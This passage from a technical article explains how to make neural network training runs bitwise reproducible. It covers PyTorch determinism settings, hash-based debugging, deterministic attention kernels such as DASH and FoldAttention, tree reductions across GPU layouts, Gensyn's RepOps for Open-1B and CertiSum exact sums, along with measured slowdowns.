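| Disturbance | Effect on loss barriers | Effect on predictions or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One small perturbation | Fades early | Fades early |
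| Randomness until the end of training | Fades after a few passes | Remains much longer |

The late effect appears only when the randomness continues and researchers measure predictions or accuracy instead of barriers. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, and differences in learning rate and training length between the studies may also have contributed. It is weak evidence about late rounding noise, which continues to the end like a changed data order but is far smaller at each step. To settle that case, researchers would need to switch on only the GPU's noise late in a run, then measure barriers and disagreement on the same models.

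The dispute matters little for two ordinary runs with the same seed, because their first rounding differences usually arise within the first few steps, when both teams found training to be sensitive. The timing matters more if the runs stay identical until later, for example until one resumes from a checkpoint with a different layout, has a hardware fault, or receives inserted data halfway through.

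### Reinforcement learning

In ordinary training, two runs with the same data order process the same examples, no matter how much their weights differ. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions produce the data. A difference in the weights can therefore change an action, which changes the data for later steps, which changes the weights further.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone call this a cascading effect in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They studied it with Breakout, an Atari game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. They used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future score from each possible action. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one to explore. It stores the outcomes of its last million actions and draws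 its training batches from them.

A last-bit difference in the estimates can change the action only when the top two actions are nearly tied. If it does, the paddle moves differently, and the two runs start to store different experiences.

Five networks trained with the same seeds and deterministic GPU operations learned identically, each reaching a final score of 146.7. Five more networks trained with the same seeds, but with nondeterministic GPU operations allowed, had an average final score of 126.5 and a standard deviation of 15.7, or 12.4% of the average. Different initial weights produced a larger spread, 43.6%.

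For tens of thousands of steps, the differences between the runs with GPU noise were too small to change any action. The program also chose most of its early actions at random, and the shared seed made those choices the same in every run. Once actions differed, the scores spread further apart as training continued.

These percentages are rough. A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, and the experiment covered only one game. Each run's score also fluctuated between evaluations, even with deterministic training, so some of the final spread reflects when training stopped. But the five deterministic runs had no spread, so GPU noise must have caused all the differences in the second group.

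Language models trained by reinforcement learning have a similar feedback loop within each answer. Every token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so one changed token can alter the rest of the text and therefore the data for the next update. If small errors grow exponentially during generation, a Lyapunov exponent would give the rate, but according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, nobody has yet measured this exponent for a language model.

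## Making repeated runs bitwise identical on one setup, and the cost

An engineer can make a training run repeat bit for bit on the same machines by fixing the data, the random draws, the choice of kernels and the order in which each kernel adds numbers. Most of this takes only a few settings. For a language model, the largest slowdown usually comes from the backward pass of attention, whose fastest kernels use atomic additions. Recent figures for the slowdown of a whole training step range from less than 0.5% to more than a third.

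AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's Primus training software, distinguishes runs that share their seeds from runs that are bitwise deterministic, and says that fixing seeds adds little overhead. Bitwise determinism also requires the arithmetic to produce identical results on every run.

### The settings, in order

These steps are for PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs. The environment variables in steps 5 and 6 have to be set before the program starts.

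1. Fix the seeds. `torch.manual_seed` seeds PyTorch's generators on the CPU and on every GPU, while Python and NumPy need their own seeds. PyTorch points out that some libraries create separate NumPy generator objects, which ignore NumPy's global seed, so the program has to seed each of those too. If background processes prepare the data, the loader also needs a seeded generator and a function that seeds Python and NumPy in every process.

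2. Fix the data state. Both runs must start from the same weights, optimizer state and position in the data, with the same number of loader processes. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that prepares data during training and keeps the global batches identical on any number of GPUs, provided the data recipe stays the same. On a single setup an ordinary loader can be enough, and hashing each batch in both runs will confirm it.

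3. Turn on deterministic mode with `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. The option `warn_only=True` looks like a milder version of the same setting, but with it the fast attention kernels print one warning and go on using their varying backward passes. The mode also fills newly reserved memory with a known value. Otherwise a faulty program that reads memory before writing to it could pick up whatever an earlier calculation left there.

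4. Turn off autotuning. `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` makes cuDNN choose the same convolution algorithm every time. That algorithm may itself give varying results, which deterministic mode prevents, so a run with convolutions needs both settings. For kernels written in Triton, the engineer can record the autotuner's choice once and use it in every later run.

5. Set the cuBLAS workspace. The *Reproducibility* page for vime, which combines the Megatron-LM training software with the vLLM inference program, sets `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` to `:4096:8`. This reserves eight buffers of 4,096 KiB each, so the scratch memory for a matrix multiplication no longer depends on what other streams are doing.

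6. Pin the collective algorithm and the software. The vime page sets `NCCL_ALGO` to `Ring`, which stops NCCL from switching between rings and trees. The number of channels and the placement of the GPUs still have to match, because they also affect the order of additions. A container image can fix the versions of PyTorch, cuDNN, cuBLAS and NCCL, but the GPU driver usually belongs to the host machine and needs a separate record.

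7. Replace or reject operations that have no deterministic version. When deterministic mode stops with an error, it names the operation. The engineer can then rewrite it, for example by sorting the values by key before an index addition, or use a different layer. PyTorch can't check kernels that a programmer has added from outside, so these need their own tests. Libraries may have their own switches as well. The vime page sets `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO` to 0 for NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, a library of language model layers.

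8. Run the program twice and compare hashes of the weights and optimizer state after every step.

### Finding the first mismatch

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and changing even one bit of the data almost certainly changes the string. To compare two runs, the program hashes the raw bytes of every array of weights and optimizer state after each step and logs the results. If the two runs' logs match, their models are almost certainly identical. Rhyner's team tested their method this way, using fingerprints of the arrays at each step and hashes of the final weights and optimizer state.

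Matching losses don't show that two runs are identical, because the loss is a single rounded number and can match when some weights already differ. When the losses differ, they don't show which operation was responsible. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who developed the debugging tool *OpGuard* for large training runs, make this argument about both the loss and the length of the gradient, since an error in one operation is diluted across millions of others and may only become visible much later. They propose aligning two runs bit by bit instead.

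Suppose the logs agree up to step 411 and differ at step 412. The engineer loads the state saved after step 411, repeats the next step twice, and hashes the intermediate results in the order in which they arise. The first result that differs narrows down the cause:

| First difference | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The batch | Data loader, its seeds or its saved position |
| Output of a dropout layer | Random number generator |
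| Output of another layer | Forward kernel of that layer, or the choice of kernel |
| Gradient on one GPU | Backward kernel of that layer |
| Gradient after the GPUs combine their sums | Collective algorithm or gradient buckets |
| Updated weights or optimizer state | Optimizer, including any stochastic rounding |

The difference may not recur on the first attempt, because a kernel that sums in a varying order sometimes returns the same bits twice. Recording intermediate results can also change the program. If a compiler has merged several operations into one kernel, the compiler must split them again to record an intermediate value. The search may then miss a problem that occurred only in the merged kernel.

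Bitwise comparison is stricter than an ordinary equality test. Floating point has both +0 and −0, which compare as equal but have different bits and therefore different hashes. Such a mismatch still means that the runs performed different operations somewhere, even if it never affects a weight.

Hashing everything takes time. A model with eight billion weights, an FP32 master copy and AdamW's two running averages in FP32 has 96 gigabytes of state. In a long run, the program might hash it every hundred steps, and every step only when an engineer is looking for a fault. A short test can hash every step, but it should include everything that happens in the real run, such as a restart from a checkpoint, the longest sequences and a smaller final batch, because each of these can use a kernel that ordinary steps never use.

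### Attention with ordered additions

Settings can select a repeatable kernel only if one exists. For attention, the gradient of the queries, $dQ$, is hard to compute repeatably because each SM handles a strip of keys and every row of $dQ$ needs contributions from many strips.

FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode keeps this division of the work but makes the SMs add their contributions in a fixed order, such as the order of their strips. An SM that finishes a tile early waits at a barrier until its turn. *DASH* found that this lowered backward-pass throughput by up to 37.9% on NVIDIA H800 GPUs.

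Waiting is avoidable if each SM stores its contributions separately and another kernel adds them up later, but for ordinary attention this can take a lot of memory. With 16,384 tokens, query vectors of length 128 and 128 strips of keys, a full FP32 copy of $dQ$ for each strip would take

$$128 \times 16{,}384 \times 128 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 1 \text{ GiB}$$

for one *attention head*. A language model typically has dozens of heads in each layer, which perform the same calculation with different weights. A causal mask removes about half of the contributions, and a kernel can process the heads in groups, but the copies still take up memory and the GPU has to write and reread them.

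*TurboPairFormer* uses this approach in a protein-folding model. Its kernel gave bitwise identical gradients in five repeated calls for all 600 inputs tested. The buffer for $dQ$ grows with the cube of the number of tokens in the training example, because this kind of attention compares pairs of tokens. Based on the sizes given in the paper, the buffer would take about 450 megabytes per head for 768 tokens and vectors of length 32. In the backward pass, the fastest versions of the kernel without a fixed order took 2.8% to 4.1% less time for vectors of length 32, and 11.0% to 13.7% less for vectors of length 16.

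### Rescheduling the additions

*DASH* keeps the ordered additions but changes which tile each SM works on at a given moment, so that SMs spend less time waiting for one another. The paper finds good schedules using a simple model with $n$ SMs, each with one strip of keys, and $n$ tiles of queries. An SM takes time $c$ to calculate a tile and time $r$ to add the result to $dQ$, and the kernel processes $m$ heads.

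In FlashAttention-3's schedule without a mask, all SMs begin with the first query tile. They finish calculating it together and then have to add one after another, so the last SM waits for $n-1$ additions. From then on they are staggered and no longer get in each other's way. The total time is

$$T_{\text{full}} = mn(c+r) + (n-1)\,r$$

A causal mask removes nearly half of the tiles. The first strip still has $n$ of them, the next $n-1$, and the last only one. But that last SM can't add its single contribution until all the others have added theirs to the same row, and the first SM needs $n(c+r)$ per head in any case. According to the model, the mask therefore saves no time at all:

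$$T_{\text{causal}} \approx mn(c+r) + (n-1)\,r$$

The simplest remedy in *DASH* is to go through the query tiles in reverse. Every strip includes the last query tile, so all SMs can start there. The SM with the shortest strip finishes after one tile and goes straight to the next head, where it takes the longest strip. Over two heads each SM gets $n+1$ tiles, which for an even number of heads gives

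$$T_{\text{reversed}} \approx \frac{m(n+1)(c+r)}{2} + (n-1)\,r$$

The remaining term is the queue at the start. *DASH* removes it by starting each SM on a different query tile. With three SMs and no mask, the schedule is:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM 0 | Tile 0 | Tile 1 | Tile 2 |
| SM 1 | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 0 |
| SM 2 | Tile 2 | Tile 0 | Tile 1 |

No two SMs work on the same query tile at once, so none has to wait. Tile 0 always receives its contributions from SM 0, then SM 2, then SM 1, whereas FlashAttention-3 would use the order 0, 1, 2. Each kernel reproduces its own results exactly, but the two kernels' results can differ, so switching between them partway through a run would change its results.

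*DASH* proves that if all SMs have equally long lists of tasks, making one task wait for another doesn't lengthen the schedule, as long as the task it waits for comes no later in its own list than the waiting task does in its list. For a causal mask, *DASH* equalizes the lists by pairing the longest strip with the shortest, the second longest with the second shortest, and so on. The ideal times are then $mn(c+r)$ without a mask and $m(n+1)(c+r)/2$ with a causal mask.

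To see how much the schedules should matter, take four SMs and two heads, with $c = 4$ and $r = 1$:

| Schedule | No mask | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 43 | 43 |
| Reversed order | not modelled | 28 |
| Ideal | 40 | 25 |

With 128 SMs and 16 heads, the same formulas predict that reversing the order would make causal attention almost twice as fast, but the largest measured speedup for any schedule was 1.28×. *DASH* presents the model as a way to find better schedules rather than to forecast running times, and the experiments show several factors that the model omits.

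One factor is the time SMs take to signal each other. The signals pass through a segmented cache, and reaching a segment takes from about 200 to more than 500 clock cycles, depending on its distance. Without a mask, the staggered schedule was faster than FlashAttention-3 at most sequence lengths but slightly slower at 16,384 tokens, where the work for one head is spread over 128 blocks.

The ideal causal schedule also needs about ten more registers per thread to keep track of its position. For vectors of length 128, this exceeds what the chip provides, so some values go to slower memory, and the simple reversed order was faster. For vectors of length 64, the ideal schedule was the fastest. Reversing the order helped little there because FlashAttention-3 already mixes tiles from several heads, which fills much of the waiting time included in the model.

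*DASH* also timed the forward and backward passes of whole transformer blocks, which contain attention and the matrix multiplications around it. Compared with FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, the new schedules were 2% to 10% faster for language models with a causal mask and about 4% faster for models without one. The average gain was about 5%, which the developers say matches their experience training on thousands of GPUs.

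Achanta got less favourable results for *DASH* on an H100. It was about 2% slower than FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode on eight shapes taken from real models, but about 5% faster on a set of shapes like those in the original paper, where every query head has its own keys and values. Achanta's tests and the original paper's used different GPUs and possibly different versions of FlashAttention-3, so they don't establish how much speed rescheduling adds on current software. The results suggest that the gain depends heavily on the shape.

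Achanta also had to correct one line of the *DASH* code he tested. Without the correction, the gradients for causal attention with vectors of length 64 had 15 to 60 times the error of every other kernel. A repeatability test would not have caught this, because a faulty kernel can return the same wrong gradients every time.

### Rounding onto a shared grid

FoldAttention, Achanta's kernel, needs no fixed order because it rounds the contributions onto a shared grid and adds them as integers. To choose the grid, it needs to know beforehand how large the total could become. Suppose $C$ contributions $g_1, \ldots, g_C$ go into one element of the gradient, and their absolute values add up to at most $B$. The kernel chooses a scale $\alpha$, rounds each scaled contribution to the nearest integer, adds the integers and divides by the scale at the end:

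$$\alpha = 2^{\,b - \lceil \log_2 B \rceil}, \qquad \hat g_c = \mathrm{round}(\alpha g_c), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \hat g_c$$

The number $b$ sets the fineness of the grid. Achanta proves that if $C < 2^{b+1}$, no partial sum can overflow an integer of $b+2$ bits, whatever the order, and that

$$\left|\, g - \sum_{c=1}^{C} g_c \,\right| \;\le\; C\,B\,2^{-b}$$

For example, if $B = 4$ and $b = 4$, then $\alpha = 4$ and the grid consists of quarters. The contributions 1.1, −0.6 and 0.35 become 4.4, −2.4 and 1.4 after scaling, and 4, −2 and 1 after rounding. The integers add up to 3 in any order, and dividing by 4 gives 0.75. The exact sum is 0.85, so the error is 0.1, within the bound of 0.75. For $dQ$ the kernel uses $b = 30$ and 32-bit integers. With 128 contributions, the error is at most $2^{-23}B$, or about a ten-millionth of $B$.

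To find $B$ without first adding everything up, the kernel uses the structure of attention. Write $D_i = dO_i^\top o_i$ for the product of a token's output with that output's gradient, which the backward pass needs anyway. The gradient of a score is $dS_{ij} = P_{ij}(dO_i^\top v_j - D_i)$, and the attention weights $P_{ij}$ of each query are positive and sum to 1. The absolute values of $dS_{ij}$ for one query therefore add up to no more than the largest value the bracket can take. If the value vectors have length $d$, an inequality for products of vectors gives

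$$\sum_j |dS_{ij} K_{jk}| \;\le\; \Big(\max_i \lVert dO_i\rVert \,\sqrt{d}\,\max|V| \;+\; \max_i |D_i|\Big)\max|K|$$

Here $K_{jk}$ is entry $k$ of key $j$, and the maxima run over one training sequence and one set of keys. The kernel rounds $\sqrt{d}$ up to a power of two and adds a margin of about 1.6% for BF16 rounding. A preliminary kernel finds the maxima. The order of its comparisons doesn't affect the result, because taking the larger of two numbers involves no rounding. Every SM then calculates the same $B$ and uses the same grid.

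The grid has the same spacing for large and small gradient elements, so elements far below $B$ lose relative precision. Achanta compared gradients from a small Llama-type model with FP64 values and found almost the same overall error for FoldAttention and FlashAttention-3. The results varied for elements at least a million times smaller than the largest in their group. FoldAttention's typical error on these elements was about half of FlashAttention-3's in two of the six cases. In the last layer at the end of training, however, FoldAttention's typical error was 46% and FlashAttention-3's was 0.5%, for about 2% of the elements. Adam can turn tiny gradients into sizeable updates, so these errors might matter for some weights, but they had no visible effect on the model's loss.

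In the same kernel, ordinary atomic additions for $dQ$ were 1.0% faster than the integer ones. On the eight model shapes, FoldAttention was 5% faster than the fastest kernel that sums in a varying order, but it was 3% slower on the set where every query head has its own keys. It works only on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and only for vectors of certain lengths.

With deterministic kernels, the time per training step for a Llama model with a billion parameters was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels. Three runs of 2,000 steps with the deterministic kernels ended with bitwise identical weights and a validation loss of 3.946. The nondeterministic kernels gave losses between 3.939 and 3.951.

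### How much longer a run takes

The best-known measurement of how much determinism slows training, and one of the oldest, comes from Zhuang and colleagues. In 2021 they reported overheads of up to 746% for image classifiers, meaning the slowest case took more than seven times as long. Convolutions account for most of the computation in those networks, so slow deterministic convolutions lengthen nearly the whole step. The figure is a worst case from older GPUs and software, and it is a poor guide to the slowdown for language models in 2026.

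For language models, Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% overhead for deterministic training with NVIDIA's Megatron Core in FP8 and FP4. The figure comes from *Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core*, an October 2026 blog post by Aithal and colleagues. Rhyner and colleagues' comparison doesn't give the model or the number of GPUs, so the 2% is hard to apply to other runs.

Their own timings suggest that the slowdown can be much larger. They compared their MXFP4 method with BF16 training on AMD MI350X GPUs, with and without PyTorch's deterministic mode. For larger inputs, a step with their method always took at least 0.81 times as long as ordinary BF16, but in one configuration it took only 0.59 times as long as deterministic BF16. In that configuration, deterministic mode must have made BF16 steps take at least 37% longer, since $0.81/0.59 \approx 1.37$. The same reasoning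 shows that deterministic mode added no more than about 2% for one of the smaller inputs with tensor parallelism.

| Year | What the figure covers | Cost of repeatable results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Training image classifiers, worst case | 746% overhead | Zhuang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Attention backward pass, FlashAttention-3, worst case | 37.9% lower throughput | *DASH* |
| 2026 | Attention backward pass, FlashAttention-3 and -4 | 24% and 19% more time | Achanta |
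| 2026 | Attention backward pass, protein folding | 3% to 16% more time | *TurboPairFormer* |
| 2026 | Training step, one-billion-parameter Llama with FoldAttention | Within 0.5% | Achanta |
| 2026 | Pretraining with Megatron Core | 2% | Aithal's team, cited by Rhyner's |
| 2026 | BF16 training step on AMD GPUs | From at most 2% to at least 37% | Calculated from Rhyner and colleagues |

The figures for a single kernel look worse than most of those for a whole step because the kernel is only part of the step. Throughput and time also differ. If throughput falls by a share $x$, the same work takes $1/(1-x)$ times as long, so a loss of 37.9% means 61% more time. If the kernel accounted for a share $f$ of the original step, the whole step grows by

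$$f\left(\frac{1}{1-x} - 1\right) = f\,\frac{x}{1-x}$$

If the backward pass of attention takes 15% of a step, the worst case of 61% more time for that pass makes the step $0.15 \times 0.61 \approx 9\%$ longer. Achanta's figure of 24% more time for the same kernel would make the step only 3.6% longer. The share $f$ tends to rise with the length of the training texts, because attention work grows with the square of the length while most other work grows in proportion to it. At a share of 40%, the worst case would add 24% to the step.

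This also explains how a speedup of up to 1.28 times in the kernel can yield a gain of only about 5% overall. In the example, the slower attention kernel takes 22% of the lengthened step. Making it 1.28 times as fast shortens that step by just under 5%, which leaves the step about 4% longer than without determinism. The example closely matches the average that *DASH* measured partly by luck, because it combines two worst-case numbers with an assumed share.

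Slower attention alone is unlikely to explain the 37% slowdown on AMD hardware. If the attention backward pass takes 61% longer, it would have to make up about 60% of the original step to add that much time. A change of kernels is a more likely reason. Rhyner and colleagues used the faster of two BF16 programs for each mode, and one of them, torchtitan, had to use a different attention implementation in deterministic mode. So the figure includes the time lost by giving up faster kernels as well as the time added by a fixed order.

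On a 90-day run, a 0.5% slowdown adds about 11 hours, 2% adds almost two days, and 9% adds eight days. A developer has to accept the slowdown for the whole run, because turning on deterministic mode after a loss spike can't recreate the steps that led to the spike.

### Memory, lost kernels and engineering time

Making runs identical can also take more memory. The cuBLAS buffers from step 5 take only 32 MiB, negligible on a modern GPU, but separate copies of $dQ$ can force an engineer to use smaller batches. Filling new memory with a known value slows the program a little, and PyTorch lets users turn this off if they are sure that the program never reads memory it hasn't written.

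Fast kernels may also become unavailable. PyTorch disables cuDNN's attention kernel in deterministic mode, even for forward passes that need no gradients. The vime page tells users to uninstall FlashAttention-3, presumably so that the software can't use it, although FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode. *DASH* has no schedule for batches that pack texts of different lengths, so using it may require organizing the data differently. Forcing NCCL to use rings rules out trees, which are faster for small messages.

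Pinning software also delays improvements. A new library version may have faster kernels or fix a bug, but installing it mid-run ends the guarantee that earlier and later steps use the same arithmetic. The team has to either wait until the next run to upgrade, or upgrade now and keep the old environment to replay the earlier steps. Every new layer or kernel also needs a repeatability test on the shapes the run will use. According to PyTorch, determinism can also save time by making experiments, debugging and tests for unintended changes easier.

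## Making results identical across layouts and hardware, and the cost

Repeatable kernels and pinned software reproduce a run only on the same type of GPU in the same layout. This is enough for an engineer debugging a job on its original cluster, but not if a GPU fails and the job has to continue on fewer, if the job moves to a cluster with different cards, or if an outsider wants to repeat part of the run on their own computer. Large jobs often lose GPUs. In two days of records from a company's shared cluster, Li and colleagues found that jobs with more than eight GPUs accounted for 61.7% of the failures that occurred when the cluster took GPUs back, while jobs with one GPU accounted for 5.3%.

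A system can produce identical results across layouts and processors by following one fixed reduction order on all of them. It can also add without intermediate rounding, which gives the same total in any order.

### Fixed workers on a changing number of GPUs

EasyScale, the elastic training software that Li and colleagues built, fixes the order in which data-parallel training adds gradients by using the same logical workers that keep its random draws unchanged. When one GPU runs several workers in turn, EasyScale keeps each worker's gradient separate, because adding them up as the workers finished would group the sum by GPU. It also gives each worker a permanent number for communication. Four workers on two GPUs therefore combine their gradients in the same order as four workers on four GPUs.

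Switching between workers adds little overhead because they share most of their data. All workers have the same weights and optimizer state, and the GPU frees a worker's intermediate results at the end of its backward pass. Only the gradients differ, and EasyScale moves them to the computer's main memory while the next worker runs. Launching a separate process for each worker would take far more GPU memory. Each process needs about 750 MB before it holds any part of the model, so 16 of them would fill 12 GB of a 16 GB card.

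EasyScale offers three levels of determinism. The first covers repeated runs on a fixed number of GPUs, and the second covers runs in which that number changes. Both are on by default. The third covers different types of GPU. To support it, the developers limited the number of SMs and threads in some PyTorch kernels and specified which algorithms cuDNN and cuBLAS use. Some models, especially those with convolutions, then can't use their fastest kernels. EasyScale identifies these models beforehand by checking their layers, and keeps each one on a single type of GPU.

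The method covers the backward pass, since each worker runs a complete forward and backward pass before the gradients are combined. To test it, the developers trained eight image, language and recommendation models for 100 steps on four V100 GPUs, 100 on two V100s, and 100 on one V100 and two older P100s. Rhyner and colleagues list EasyScale's reported overhead as less than 1%, but 236% for convolutional networks that run on several types of GPU.

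EasyScale handles only data parallelism. Its method for getting identical results on different GPU types dates from 2022, and specifying the same algorithm may not be enough for newer low-precision tensor cores, which differ in their internal rounding.

### One tree for every degree of tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the sums inside a layer, so fixing the order of the workers' gradients does not help. Zhang and colleagues arrange each of these sums as a binary tree that stays the same for any number of GPUs. A kernel cuts the sum into tiles, and each tile yields a partial sum $p_i$. With eight tiles, the order is always

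$$\big((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)\big)+\big((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8)\big)$$

The parentheses stay in the same place whether one, two or four GPUs compute the sum. One GPU does all seven additions. With two, each GPU computes one of the large parentheses, and they exchange a single number. With four, each GPU adds one pair, and together they do the remaining three additions.

The eight contributions in the earlier example were 100, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −100, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Adding them from left to right in BF16 gave 0.75, 0 and 1 on one, two and four GPUs. The tree gives 1 for all three GPU counts. The exact sum is 1.5, so a fixed order makes the rounding error the same everywhere but doesn't remove it.

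Zhang and colleagues prove that the order of additions is the same whenever the number of GPUs is a power of two and the tiles divide evenly among them. If a layer's tile count isn't a power of two, such as 24, the kernel can first add groups of three tiles from left to right, which leaves eight partial sums for the tree. The researchers also had to write their own all-reduce, because NCCL's tree links the GPUs within a server in a chain.

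They tested the kernels on mathematics problems with four tensor-parallel degrees (1, 2, 4 and 8) and three batch sizes, keeping the random seed fixed. Across these 12 settings, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different answers to each AIME24 problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone lowered the average to 7.87. Adding the tree-based kernels made all 12 answers identical.

Generating text on four GPUs took 22% to 63% longer with batch invariance and tree-based matrix multiplication than with ordinary BF16 kernels. Batch invariance added 10 to 33 percentage points and the tree added 5 to 30. The tree-based multiplication ran at 63% of the speed of cuBLAS in BF16, partly because it stores a partial sum for every level of the tree. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a demonstration and say further optimization could speed it up.

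They also used the kernels in reinforcement learning, where one program generated text on four GPUs with tensor parallelism and another updated the weights without it. The two programs then assigned bitwise identical probabilities to every token. The trained model solved 73% of the test problems, versus 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones. The test had only 64 problems, so the difference between 73% and 68% is about three problems.

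This experiment only needed the forward passes to match, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe tree-based kernels for the backward pass. To keep the weights identical when the tensor-parallel degree changes during training, an engineer would also need the tree in the backward pass of column-parallel layers, where the input gradient is summed across GPUs.

### The same operations on every processor

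Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B, wanted outsiders to be able to use ordinary computers to check the model's training run. Its library, RepOps, gives bitwise identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It performs every floating-point reduction in the same order and always rounds $a \times b$ before adding $c$. Apple GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, so RepOps does this on the other processors too. Donaghy and colleagues' general rule is to adopt the behaviour of the least capable machine.

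When a program divides an array by a whole number, a CPU rounds the exact quotient, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, so the results can differ in the last bit unless the divisor is a power of two. Open-1B averages gradients over six servers, so its developers multiply by the same stored value of 1/6 on every machine.

RepOps covers the backward pass and the optimizer as well as the forward pass. It computes the query gradients in attention by summing 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which, like FoldAttention's integers, give the same total in any order.

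The cluster had six servers with eight H100s each. Within a server, each GPU collects all eight contributions to its segment of the gradient and adds them in the order of the GPUs' numbers. The servers then combine their sums $g_0$ to $g_5$ as

$$\big((g_0+g_1)+(g_2+g_3)\big)+(g_4+g_5)$$

An auditor with one computer repeats a step by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. The program runs the six micro-batches of GPU 0, then those of GPU 1, and so on, and adds the gradients in the cluster's order. It combines the six servers' sums as soon as the tree allows, so it doesn't have to keep them all in memory. At the speed the developers measured on one server, a single H100 would need roughly 15 minutes per step and 2.4 years for all 80,957 steps. The developers therefore published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth, so that many auditors can divide the work.

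The order of the additions still comes from the original cluster of 48 GPUs, so a run on 32 would group the gradient differently unless it reproduced the original grouping. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the Open-1B report claims identical results for any number of devices but includes no replay on a different number. The report does describe restarts. The run had seven segments, each starting from an earlier checkpoint, and the developers compared hashes for the steps that two segments shared.

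### What Open-1B's reproducibility cost

Gensyn measured the speed of its own system against an ordinary PyTorch program with the same architecture, data and batch size. The PyTorch program used BF16. Open-1B used int8, an 8-bit integer format, for most matrix multiplications, but Gensyn also timed a BF16 version of its reproducible kernels. The speeds are in thousands of tokens per second, without hashing:

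| Servers | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, int8 | Slowdown, BF16 | Slowdown, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 12.2× | 6.8× |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 11.4× | 6.5× |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 10.1× | 5.8× |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 8.8× | 5.2× |

The figure of 5.2 to 6.8 times compares a reproducible int8 run with an ordinary BF16 run, so the faster number format offsets part of the slowdown. When both runs used the same format, the reproducible one took 8.8 to 12.2 times as long. The ratio falls with more servers mainly because the PyTorch program scaled badly over the cluster's slow network. The ratio would probably fall less on a faster network.

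The slow kernels cause most of the slowdown. On six servers, the fixed-order all-reduce took 3.54 times as long as NCCL's, but that was less than three seconds of a step that lasted more than 20. Hashing added about six seconds, and the actual run hashed every step, which lowered its speed on six servers to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Gensyn's training took 27.8 days, and the PyTorch program could have finished it in about four.

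Using int8 also made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the BF16 PyTorch model, so the probability it gave the correct next token was about 18% lower on (geometric) average. The number format caused this gap, but Gensyn chose int8 to make reproducible training practical.

A second advantage of integers is that they can be added in any order without changing the result. The product of two int8 numbers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so the longest sum in Open-1B's forward layers, which has 5,632 products, stays below 93 million. A 32-bit integer can hold more than two billion, so the sum is always exact.

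### Checking that a sum is exact

Rhyner and colleagues' CertiSum method applies the same idea to floating-point numbers in MXFP4. Older software could add floating-point numbers exactly by using very wide registers, but Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 16 times for matrix multiplication with one such library, ExBLAS. CertiSum avoids most of this work by checking which sums the ordinary hardware has already computed exactly.

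Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products of two rows. CertiSum writes the numbers in each row as whole multiples $a_k$ and $b_k$ of a common unit, which is half the smallest block scale in that row. The sum is exact in any order if

$$T = \sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

because every partial sum is then a whole number that FP32 can store. The common unit must also be neither too large nor too small for FP32, and the tensor cores must really keep 24 bits.

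In a small example, two rows of four numbers give four products, and each block has two numbers instead of MXFP4's 32. The first row's blocks have scales of 1 and 4, and the second row's blocks both have a scale of 1. Each row's unit is therefore 1/2, and the products are multiples of 1/4.

| | Block 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | −1.5 | 8 | 2 |
| $a_k$ | 6 | −3 | 16 | 4 |
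| Second row | 1 | 4 | −6 | 0.5 |
| $b_k$ | 2 | 8 | −12 | 1 |
| $a_k b_k$ | 12 | −24 | −192 | 4 |

The products add up to −200 quarters, or −50. Because their absolute values add up to $T = 232$, no partial sum can exceed 232 in magnitude, whichever products the GPU adds first, and the sum is therefore exact.

Calculating $T$ this way for every output would take as long as the matrix multiplication itself. CertiSum therefore records three numbers for each row when it converts the row to MXFP4: the sum of the absolute values, $L$, the largest absolute value, $M$, and the sum of the squares, $Q$. They give three upper limits on $T$:

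$$T \le L_a M_b, \qquad T \le L_b M_a, \qquad T^2 \le Q_a Q_b$$

In the example, the limits are 29 × 12 = 348, 23 × 16 = 368 and $\sqrt{317 \times 213} \approx 260$. The smallest, 260, is above the true value of 232 but far below $2^{24}$, so the sum passes the check. The check takes the same time for four products as for 4,096, and each row's three numbers can be reused for every output that uses the row.

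If an output fails, CertiSum can repeat the check block by block, which gives a tighter limit. It can also run a second MXFP4 multiplication with all signs removed, which calculates $T$ itself, with an allowance for rounding. An output that fails all the checks may still be correct, but CertiSum can't confirm it.

### Repairing and merging

CertiSum recomputes such an output from the same MXFP4 numbers. It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass the check, or add the products in FP64, which represents whole numbers up to $2^{53}$ exactly. If neither is enough, it uses an integer of eighteen 32-bit words, which is wide enough for every combination of MXFP4 scales in sums of up to about 33 million products.

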